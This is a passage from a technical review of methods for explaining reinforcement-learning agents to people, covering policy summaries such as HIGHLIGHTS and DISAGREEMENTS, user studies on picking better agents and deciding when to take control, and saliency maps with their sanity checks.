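Another option is to choose the next example according to what the viewer believes so far. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a way to do this in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Their modelled viewer infers rewards, but assigns each possible reward a probability instead of simply keeping or eliminating it. An example's score is

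$$\frac{P(a\mid s,R^*)}{\text{average of }P(a\mid s,R)\text{ over the viewer's beliefs}},$$

where $R^*$ is the agent's true reward and $P(a\mid s,R)$ is the probability that an agent with reward $R$ would take action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent takes an action 90% of the time and the viewer expects it 30% of the time, the score is 3. If the viewer already expects it 90% of the time, the score is 1. The method therefore concentrates on what would surprise the viewer. It plans a whole sequence of steps with a high total score, since the agent has to pass through some states to reach others.

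A ratio can also give high scores to rare actions. Suppose the agent turns left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, while the viewer expects 98% and 2%. Turning left scores about 0.92 and turning right scores 5, so the demonstration would show a move the agent rarely makes. That might correct the beliefs of a viewer who reasons exactly as the model assumes, but a viewer who copies actions would learn the wrong habit. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate their method on a small grid with three goals, and leave tests on people and a comparison with machine teaching to future work.

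A teacher can also test viewers to find out what they believe. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes lessons that begin with simple demonstrations and gradually get harder. Learners take tests during the lessons and may get extra demonstrations after a wrong answer. This approach relies less on a correct model of the viewer, because the tests reveal some of the model's errors, but it takes more of the viewer's time than a single set of clips.

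### Clips in which two agents disagree

Separate summaries can be a poor way to compare agents. Two good Pac-Man agents will probably both escape from a ghost at the same junction, so they will look alike if each summary consists of such escapes. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's place. Saulières lists only two works that summarise policies to compare them.

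One of these is *I Don't Think So*, in which Amitai and Amir introduced an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS. It looks for states in which two agents would choose different actions:

1. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At every step, the program asks the other agent, the Disagreer, what it would do.
2. If the answers differ, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer play on from there for a few steps.
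3. The program then returns to the saved state and continues with the Leader until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game come up.

The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it wouldn't work from recordings alone.

Many disagreements are trivial. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, only for both to end up in the same place a few seconds later. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by where they lead. It rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1, because the agents may have learned on different scales. It then adds the two agents' valuations of a state to get $V(s)$, and scores the disagreement as

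$$\big|V(s_L)-V(s_D)\big|,$$

where $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the last states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach. If the agents value the Leader's last state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.4, the score is $|1.5-0.7|=0.8$.

This score works well when one agent is better than the other, but it can miss a difference in preferences. Suppose each agent values its own last state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. The two agents' values for each state then add up to 1.1, so the disagreement scores zero. A fast driver and a cautious one might differ in this way, and a buyer would want to know.

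Amitai and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS and DISAGREEMENTS summaries on three agents that played Frogger, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. They asked 74 people which agent in each pair was better. All three agents played reasonably well, and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better one. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs, including the pair with almost equal scores ($p=0.018$).

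Part of the advantage of DISAGREEMENTS may come from the display. HIGHLIGHTS viewers watched one five-clip video of each agent. DISAGREEMENTS viewers also watched two five-clip videos, but every clip showed both agents at once, so they saw each agent twice as often and in identical situations. Testing randomly chosen states in the same paired display would show how much the choice of disagreements adds.

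In a second study, 45 people watched agents drive on a busy motorway and said which one gave more priority to a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents ($p=0.014$), but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane, which made it easy to confuse with an agent rewarded for driving there. On one question about another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

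Even a perfect summary of disagreements leaves out what the agents have in common. If both agents drive too fast in fog, the summary does not show it, because they act the same way there. This matters little to someone who only has to choose the better agent, but someone deciding whether to use either of them also needs a summary of the chosen agent.

### Judging whether an update helped

An agent that learns from people's corrections can get worse, and the person who corrected it may not notice. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied which clips help people notice. Their agent collected coloured balls on a small board while avoiding lava. Participants watched it play and corrected its moves, and the system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. This happened five times. Except in a control group, participants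 could reject each update after watching the old and new policies side by side.

One group saw the board on which they had just corrected the agent, another saw a board chosen at random, and a third saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. The control group saw no comparison and got every update automatically. The analysis included 280 people.

The high-contrast board was best for judging whether an update had helped on average across 18 boards. Its advantage was largest when the update had done harm. People who saw it judged 72.7% of harmful updates correctly, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The corrected board was better for judging an update's effect on that board alone. When an update had helped there, people who saw the corrected board were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the high-contrast board.

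People's impressions didn't match these results. Overall satisfaction was about the same in the three groups, and those who saw the familiar board felt most strongly that they could see how their corrections had changed the agent. They were right, but an agent may improve on the board where someone corrected it and get worse on others. In the control group, updates helped in 74% of cases on the corrected board and 65% on average over all boards.

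Choosing the high-contrast board requires knowing how many points each policy would score on every board. The experiment's scoring rule was fixed in advance, but a system with such a rule could calculate which policy is better without asking anyone. Outside the laboratory, people correct agents largely because nobody has written down exactly what they want. A practical version would therefore have to find contrasting situations without a known score, perhaps by looking for places where the policies act differently.

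The board with the largest contrast can also be unrepresentative. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten on the remaining one, it helps on average, but the viewer sees only the loss. A caption giving the number of boards on which each policy did better would correct this impression, and the clip would still show what went wrong on the worst board.

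## Experiments on what people learn from state summaries

In most user studies of summaries, people watch a few clips and answer questions about the agent, and researchers check the answers against its actual behaviour. These studies give fairly good evidence that well-chosen clips help people pick the better of two agents. There is much less evidence that clips help people predict an agent's failures.

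### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir ran two experiments with their three Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The clips left out the game score, so participants had to judge how the agents played.

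In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, clips from the start of play, and randomly chosen clips. In the second, 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and random clips. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents with each kind of summary.

Amir and Amir report the results as *odds ratios*, which compare the odds of a correct choice under two kinds of summary. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, using an invented baseline in which people choose correctly half the time with the weaker summary.

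| Comparison | Odds ratio | Correct choices, if the weaker summary gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, first experiment | 2.38 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 3.06 | 75% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 | 84% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair only | 4.2 | 81% |

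Random clips are a fairer comparison than clips from the start of play, which misled people and so made the first ratio larger. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than random clips only for the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents are hard to tell apart with any summary, while the best and worst are easy to distinguish even with random clips. In the second experiment, the advantage over random clips did not vary detectably between pairs of agents.

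HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents. Participants often explained their choice by saying that ghosts caught the 200-episode agent in one clip, or that the 400-episode agent ate ghosts, so one or two clips may account for most of the improvement. Random summaries could differ from person to person, but everyone seems to have watched the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of each agent. With 48 viewers, the experiment can show that one pair of videos is easier to judge than another, but not that the algorithm would help as much with other agents, or even with another recording of the same ones.

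Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on both the easiest and the hardest pairs, but their choices improved significantly only on the hardest. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise researchers across the field for often measuring confidence or self-reported understanding, which shows what users think of an explanation but not whether it helps them do anything.

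### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues tested critical states on a task closer to a supervisor's job, deciding when to take over from an agent. Their first study used Pong and 72 people in six groups. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand so that each contained at most one error. One group saw a correct set. Other groups saw a set with an unimportant state (a false positive), a set with no example of a ball coming from above (a false negative), or a set in which the policy made a wrong move. A control group was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

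The wrong move had a strong effect. People who saw it trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help ($p<0.0001$ for each). False positives and false negatives had no significant effect on these ratings. With only about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the result fits the earlier worry that viewers won't notice when a summary has no red light in it, since they would have to think of the missing state themselves.

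Almost half of the people who had seen the policy act correctly in a critical state still chose to take control in a similar one.

The second study used two neural-network policies for highway driving. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. Sixty people in three groups saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw randomly chosen states, and the third saw one minute of driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine test situations, seven of them critical.

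People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the weaker policy than from the better one ($p=0.001$). The other two groups made no significant distinction. Stated trust followed the same pattern in the critical-states group, but the differences between the policies weren't significant. The study therefore supports an effect on when people say they would take control of the car, but gives only weak evidence of an effect on how much they say they trust it.

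Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control of *either* policy in the seven critical situations. Huang and colleagues interpret this as increased trust, but the weaker policy fails in at least two of those situations. Because their analysis pools all seven, it shows that people could tell the policies apart, but not whether they would have taken control when the weaker one was about to crash.

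### Mixing good moments with bad ones

A summary might reveal more weaknesses if its clips were chosen by more than one criterion. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio compared 11 kinds of summary of three Frogger agents. One agent played well. A second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and running out of moves accounted for 70% of the lives it lost. The third was the agent with the huge penalty for dying in the river.

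They recruited 82 people and analysed answers from 77, after removing those who had rushed or failed a quiz on the rules. Each person saw six kinds of summary and believed that the players were human. Among other questions, they said which parts of the board each player needed to practise. Sequeira and Gervasio compared these answers with where the agents died in 2,000 test games. In the table, 0 means that the answers matched the deaths and 1 means that they were as different as possible:

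| Clips in the summary | Good agent | Overcautious agent | Water-fearing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four high-value moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Four low-value moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Two of each | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Four frequent situations | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Four rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Two of each | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each of the six kinds | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

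The mix of frequent and rare situations worked best overall. It led to accurate answers for the first two agents and the least inaccurate ones for the third. Mixing high-value and low-value moments was less dependable. It worked very well for the overcautious agent but was the worst of all 11 kinds of summary for the good agent, perhaps because showing two low-value moments out of four made failure look common.

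Showing one clip of each kind also worked badly, even though this summary was longer and more varied than the others. Participants were least confident with it. Sequeira and Gervasio think that the variety confused participants, who then underrated the agents because half of the clips showed rare or uncertain situations. A summary designed for coverage can therefore include every kind of situation on the designer's list and still give viewers a worse idea of the agent than a narrower summary would.

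Participants couldn't tell from any summary what was wrong with the water-fearing agent. It could cross the road but wouldn't jump onto the logs, and because it avoided the water, cars usually hit it as it moved off the strip of grass before the river. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere.

The scores for this agent are hard to interpret, however, because they are based on the assumption that an agent needs practice in the places where it dies. The agent never died in the river, so correctly answering "river" made the score worse. The measure also leaves out lives lost by running out of moves, which was the overcautious agent's main problem. Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether the kind of summary changed people's answers, and it often did, but they did not test whether the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. None of the 11 summaries used gaps between action values,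 so the study doesn't show whether its best mix would beat HIGHLIGHTS.

### Prose and diagrams in place of clips

Viewers have to work out what a set of clips has in common. In the 2025 version of their study, Admoni and colleagues tested whether prose written by a language model would do better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The three agents in the study had to unlock a door with a key. One could see everything in front of it, one saw only a three-by-three area, and one moved at random. Participants read or watched a summary, then picked the matching agent from three 20-second videos.

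The kind of summary made no significant difference for any of the agents ($p=0.31$, $0.41$ and $0.39$). The abstract says that the prose summaries "match or surpass" clips on this task, but the results don't support that claim or show that the two are equally good. About half of the 192 people in the analysis used each kind of summary, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

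People still preferred the prose by a wide margin. For the short-sighted agent, they were also more confident with it ($p=0.0008$) without being significantly more accurate. Some participants liked that the prose explained *why* the agent acted. But the language model worked from descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were inferences. Six graduate students checked the summaries and found an average precision of 82%, counting partly correct points as half. One summary included the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls", but none of the students who assessed it agreed.

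Several agents working together pose another problem for summaries, because a separate account of each can be accurate while the combined picture is wrong. Suppose two rescue robots follow one of three plans:

- in 40% of runs, robot A fights the fire and robot B rescues the victim;
- in 30%, A rescues the victim and B fights the fire;
- in 30%, A rescues the victim and B does nothing.

Rescuing the victim is the most common task for both A and B. Someone who reads the two summaries side by side would expect both robots to go to the victim, which never happens.

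*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises whole runs. For the three most frequent plans, the summary lists which robots do each task and which tasks must come before others. In a study of 20 people recruited from university mailing lists, participants answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the summary and 3.1 with a separate graph for each robot ($p\le0.01$). They rated the summary significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, even though they already knew how well they had done with each display.

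People liked Admoni and colleagues' prose, although it did not measurably improve their performance. The joint summary did improve performance, with little difference in how much people liked it. However, Boggess and colleagues asked about facts in the display, such as whether one task must come before another. Looking up such facts is useful, but easier than predicting what robots will do in a new situation. *AgentGUI* (2026) used similar questions to test a display for the traces of language-model agents. Its eight participants answered 93% of questions correctly with the new display, compared with 80% using an existing dashboard.

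### Whether dramatic clips mislead

HIGHLIGHTS deliberately over-represents important states. This is harmless if viewers know how the program chose the clips and only want to see how the agent acts when its choices matter most. But viewers may wrongly treat the clips as a representative sample of the agent's play.

HIGHLIGHTS viewers were not asked in any of these studies how often the agent gets into trouble. The nearest evidence comes from a question in the Frogger study about where each agent spends most of its time. When people saw only clips of high-value moments, the mismatch between their answers and the truth was 0.09 for the good agent, but 0.70 for the overcautious one and 0.60 for the water-fearing one. Clips of rare situations gave similar results. Selected moments can therefore distort people's sense of what an agent normally does, although clips of frequent situations also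 misled them about the overcautious agent (0.55).

Dramatic clips can make an agent look either worse or better than it is. An agent that is nearly always safe will seem reckless if all five clips show ghosts close behind it. But suppose ghosts catch an agent in 20% of its close encounters. Five close encounters chosen at random would all end in escape 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), and the agent would look flawless. Best-minus-worst importance may add to this bias, because it gives a score near zero to moments when no action can save the agent.

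Watching a plausible process may also make people too trusting. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Several participants accepted wrong results because the steps looked logical. When the agent had failed, people judged its work correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with the display that focused most on outcomes. The tasks weren't balanced between displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The finding may still apply to HIGHLIGHTS clips, which also mostly show process and end ten steps after the chosen state, whether or not the danger has passed.

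Sequeira and Gervasio suggest giving viewers figures for the agent's overall performance and a short description of what each clip represents. Both would be easy to add, and a study could test them by asking viewers with and without this information to estimate how often the agent fails.

### Few agents and easy questions

The evidence comes from Pac-Man, Pong, Frogger, a simple driving simulator and small grids. Most participants were paid online workers who had just learned the rules. An engineer who supervises factory robots would know the task much better and might notice a missing critical state that a newcomer to Pong would overlook. The studies of single agents used only two or three agents each. Recruiting more participants makes the results for those agents more precise, but testing whether a method works in general requires more agents.

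The choice of task is a bigger limitation. Picking the better Pac-Man player mostly requires noticing which one eats more ghosts. Lage and colleagues had people predict an agent's actions in new states, which is much closer to foreseeing a failure, and people averaged no more than 45% correct with any summary. Huang and colleagues asked about taking control, which is also closer to what a supervisor needs. They checked the answers state by state in Pong, where they had designed the errors by hand, but their statistical test for the trained driving policies pooled all the critical situations.

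Most of these studies also tested people straight away, so they didn't measure how well people remember a summary, which a supervisor may need to recall days later. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* is an exception. Of its 39 participants, 30 came back for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. With only eight to 12 people in each of three groups, that test could detect only large differences between teaching methods.

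*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) objects that work on critical states and summaries relies only on user studies for evaluation, which makes it hard to scale up or to compare results. The point about scale is fair, but automatic scores such as coverage wouldn't have revealed that the most varied Frogger summary confused people.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a test that is both automatic and practical. They would break an agent on purpose, for instance by making a temperature sensor read five degrees too high, and give an AI coding agent an explanation method to help it find and repair the fault. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair recovers:

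$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{broken}}}.$$

Rachum and colleagues have designed an experiment to measure how much explanation methods, including HIGHLIGHTS, help a coding agent make a repair. One agent would use the explanation method, and a second would attempt the same repair without it. Rachum and colleagues have not published results, and they acknowledge that a method that helps a coding agent may not help a person.

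Evidence on diagnosis is mixed. Rachum and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who viewed HIGHLIGHTS summaries formed more correct first guesses about an agent than people who could query its behaviour. Those with the query tool did better only after using it to check their guesses.

Rachum and colleagues also predict that some explanations will do harm by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. This could happen with clips of the Frogger agent that avoids water. A developer who saw cars repeatedly hit the frog might spend weeks improving how it crosses roads, when the fault was the penalty for falling in the river.

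## State summaries compared with saliency maps

Viewers of clips have to guess which parts of the input influenced a decision. Saliency maps are meant to show those parts, but different methods of calculating a map can produce different results for the same decision.

### Blurring parts of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, find out what matters to an agent by hiding it. Their program blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network again and measures how much its output changes. The output is a list of numbers, one per action, which the network converts into action probabilities. If $\pi_u(I)$ is the list for the original frame and $\pi_u(I')$ the list for the blurred one, the patch scores

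$$S=\tfrac12\lVert\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2.$$

The program repeats this for patches centred every five pixels and overlays the scores on the frame as a colour. Covering a patch with a grey square would be simpler, but would add edges and a colour that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain.

One agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time. From watching it, they thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But the saliency maps showed that as the ball approached, the agent's output depended on little except the position of its own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a series of moves that works because this opponent always behaves the same way. A match against a different opponent would test this.

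### Passing relevance back through the network

Huber and colleagues used a method called *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which changes nothing in the input. It starts with the output for the chosen action and divides that number among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It then does the same for the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. The share that neuron $j$ receives from neuron $k$ is

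$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{z^+_{jk}}{\sum_{i}z^+_{ik}}\,R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ and $z^+_{jk}$ is what neuron $j$ contributed to it, with negative contributions counted as zero. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 6, 2 and −3. It passes 7.5 to the first neuron, 2.5 to the second and nothing to the third. No relevance disappears on the way, so the pixels' scores add up to the original output.

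On Atari Pac-Man, this rule highlighted nearly every object on the screen, so Huber and colleagues changed it for the layers that scan the image for local patterns. In most of these layers, a neuron now passes all its relevance to its largest contributor, so the first neuron in the example would get the full 10. The new maps concentrate on the area around Pac-Man and are easier to read, but the network still uses the same information.

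### One Pac-Man frame

Consider again the junction with a ghost on Pac-Man's left and a power pellet on his right. Suppose the network's outputs for left, right, up and down are −2, 3, 0 and 0, which correspond to a 90% probability of going right. The table shows what might happen when a program blurs three parts of the screen, and three ways to score the change. (The outputs are invented.)

| Blurred region | New outputs | Squared change, all actions | Fall in the output for "right" | Fall in the probability of "right" |
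|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 2, 3, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 | 22 points |
| Power pellet | −2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 34 points |
| Score display | −4, 1, −2, −2 | 8 | 2 | 0 points |

Greydanus and colleagues' formula makes the ghost and the score display equally bright in the saliency map. Measuring only the change in the output for "right" removes the ghost from the map, while measuring the change in the probability of "right" removes the score display, because blurring the display lowers all four outputs equally and so doesn't affect the choice.

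Saliency maps for deep Q-networks can highlight features that show how good the situation is rather than which action is best, because the network's outputs reflect both. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods that alter the input. Four of them regularly highlighted the game score, which is a good clue to the value of a state. The fifth, SARFA, is based on how much the chosen action's probability falls, and none of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the score.

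None of the three maps of the junction shows what happens next, or whether Pac-Man is fleeing a bright ghost or hunting it. A clip of the same moment would show him turn right, eat the pellet and go after the ghosts. With the ghost blurred, the probability of going right is still 68%, so he would probably have gone that way without it, but a viewer of the clip would probably conclude that he turned right to escape the ghost. Neither the clip nor the maps show what he does when the ghost is on the right.

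Greydanus and colleagues give an example of saliency maps revealing something that behaviour alone did not. Their Pac-Man agents were poor at avoiding ghosts. The maps showed that several partly trained agents weren't tracking the ghosts or even Pac-Man himself, and seemed to work out his position from the corridors he had already cleared. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that there was no direct penalty for being caught.

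### Access, cost and typical errors

| | State summary | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What does the agent do in notable situations? | Which parts of the input influenced this decision? |
| Scope | A few episodes, from which the viewer extrapolates | One decision |
| Access needed | Traces and, for most importance scores, action values | For blurring, the ability to run the network on altered inputs; for relevance propagation, its weights |
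| Cost | One network run per state, which the agent needs anyway to play | For blurring, hundreds of extra runs per frame; for relevance propagation, one backward pass |
| Viewer effort | Watching several clips and generalising from them | Interpreting a new map for every decision |
| Typical error | Leaving out a behaviour | Looking plausible without reflecting the decision |

Greydanus and colleagues use frames of 80 by 80 pixels, so placing a patch every five pixels requires 256 extra runs of the agent's network per frame. Making saliency maps this way for five clips of 21 states each would take about 27,000 runs, compared with 10,000 to record the trace from which Huber and colleagues chose their clips.

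Saliency maps also give viewers more to take in. Huber and colleagues' videos ran at 30 frames per second and the agent made a decision every four frames, so a new map appeared 7.5 times a second. They smoothed the transitions and let viewers pause, but some viewers still found the highlighting hard to follow.

A misleading saliency map is harder to detect than an incomplete summary. Watching more clips may reveal a behaviour that the summary left out, but a bright area around Pac-Man looks sensible whether or not the network relied on it.

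### Tests that randomise the network's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for saliency maps of image classifiers. The check replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and makes a new map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that fails this check on a picture of a bird. The bird's outline stays visible in the map however many layers are random, because the map is partly a copy of the picture. According to the book, passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent the decision.

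Huber and colleagues tested whether their own maps depend on the network's learned weights, using 1,000 Pac-Man states. The maps did, but they depended too little on the last layers, which turn visual features into action values. As a result, the maps don't distinguish well between actions, so a map for "left" may look much like a map for "right". A bright area around Pac-Man is therefore evidence that the network used that area, but it doesn't show why the agent went right.

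In Huber, Limmer and André's comparison, the saliency maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method depended little on the output layer, which affects the decision most directly. Blacking out patches instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on that layer, so the weakness was in the formula that adds up changes across all actions.

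*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the check because a map depends on the task as well as the network, and even networks with random weights can be surprisingly capable, so a map may stay the same for reasons unrelated to the method. On tasks designed to remove this problem, a method that had looked bad in the original check did as well as the plain gradient.

Huber, Limmer and André also ran a more demanding test, in which they covered the whole frame, uncovered pixels 84 at a time, starting with those a map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the network's preference for its original action returned. With black as the cover, SARFA scored 1.70 on Pac-Man and randomly generated maps scored 0.06. With random noise as the cover, SARFA scored −0.74, worse than the random maps' −0.22. No method did well in every version of the test. A map seems to show how sensitive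 the agent is to one particular way of hiding information, and hiding it another way may give a different result.

In this experiment, the researchers could tune the methods on only ten states, so they tried choosing these with the summary method HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The chosen states represented the full recording better than random ones only when the algorithm was set to pick states that were very different from one another. With a looser setting, they were worse than random. This supports the case for diversity with evidence that doesn't depend on people's opinions of the summaries.

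### What people read into a map

Even an accurate saliency map has to be interpreted. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some seem impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. A clip can show the agent shooting a diver, but it is unclear what experiment could show that the agent misunderstood what the diver was.

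Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game itself and making new maps:

- In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break through a wall of bricks, a map highlighted a gap in the wall. This fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right, so it depended on where the gap was.
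- In *Amidar*, which resembles Pac-Man, enemies near the player seemed to be brighter. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.
- Also in *Amidar*, the score display was often as bright as the player. The researchers replaced the score with false numbers. The agent earned less, especially when the numbers jumped around, but the display stayed about as bright as before.

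They conclude that maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. The last experiment counts only partly against maps, though. The agent played worse with false scores, so it did depend on the display, as the map indicated. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the display.

Huber, Limmer and André object that these tests still rely on people to inspect the maps and invent the explanations, which is partly why they developed automatic tests. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to this criticism differently in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They label the objects in 50 frames, add up the relevance that falls on each object, and average the totals. They repeat this during training to show how the agent's reliance on each object develops. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the averages must come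 from the network. They also check the results against behaviour, for example by changing the colour of the bricks in *Breakout*, and found that differences in the averages corresponded to measurable differences in how agents behaved.

This brings a local explanation closer to a global one, but the result depends on which 50 frames the researchers use. Each frame must contain every labelled object, with no overlaps. A Pac-Man version would therefore leave out the moment when a ghost catches Pac-Man, because the two overlap.

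### Clips with and without maps

Saliency maps can help when an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal what information it relies on. Greydanus and colleagues trained one *Breakout* agent to copy an expert, with the expert's next move encoded in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. A control agent saw random values there. The two played almost identically. When 31 students watched ordinary videos, 35.5% thought the control agent had the more robust strategy. After they saw the same videos with maps, 58.1% did. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may come from watching the agents twice, but 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information.

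Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps on a more ordinary problem and compared their effect with the effect of choosing better clips. Their 133 participants saw summaries of three Atari Pac-Man agents. One was trained on the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pellets, and one got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Four groups of 33 or 34 people saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were chosen using the gap between a state's best and second-best action values as its importance. Because a single random summary could be unusually good or bad, the researchers made ten and showed one to each participant in the random-clip groups.

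No group saw only saliency maps, because each map is made for a particular state, and showing one means choosing a state. Studies of maps usually don't test the effect of this choice, so an effect attributed to the maps may come partly from well-chosen states.

Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them. The last column of the table gives the *rank-biserial correlation*, a measure of effect size. A value of 0.34 means that a random member of the first group would outscore a random member of the second about 67% of the time, counting ties as half.

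| Task | Comparison | Average results | p | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking objects | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips, no maps | 2.50 and 1.50 | 0.008 | 0.34 |
| Picking objects | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips, both with maps | 2.55 and 0.73 | 0.00003 | 0.58 |
| Choosing the better agent | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips, no maps | 70% and 54% correct | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| Choosing the better agent | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips, both with maps | 71% and 65% correct | 0.180 | 0.13 |
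| Choosing the better agent | Maps against no maps, random clips | 65% and 54% correct | 0.062 | 0.21 |
| Describing strategies | Maps against no maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.13 and 1.50 | 0.088 | 0.20 |

The choice of clips made a significant difference in three of the four comparisons. Adding saliency maps never made a significant difference, although it came close twice. The maps may have helped people choose between agents when the clips were random, but people gained almost nothing from them when the clips were already good.

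The written descriptions improved mainly because participants noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. This observation earned a point for every agent, so the score partly measured whether participants had read the saliency maps. Well-chosen clips were more useful for working out what an agent pursued, such as power pellets or edible ghosts.

With random clips, saliency maps may have made people worse at picking objects. People who saw the maps averaged 0.73, compared with 1.50 for people who didn't. Huber and colleagues report $p=0.965$ because they tested only whether maps *improved* the score. A test for the opposite effect would have given about 0.035. This is one of several comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but a map of an uneventful moment may well draw attention to objects that don't matter to the agent's strategy.

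Most participants ignored the maps when they explained their answers, and others misread them. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the screen, but it was spread out because the agent hadn't yet learned what was important. Experience with AI might help people use the maps. The few participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them per group, so this is weak evidence.

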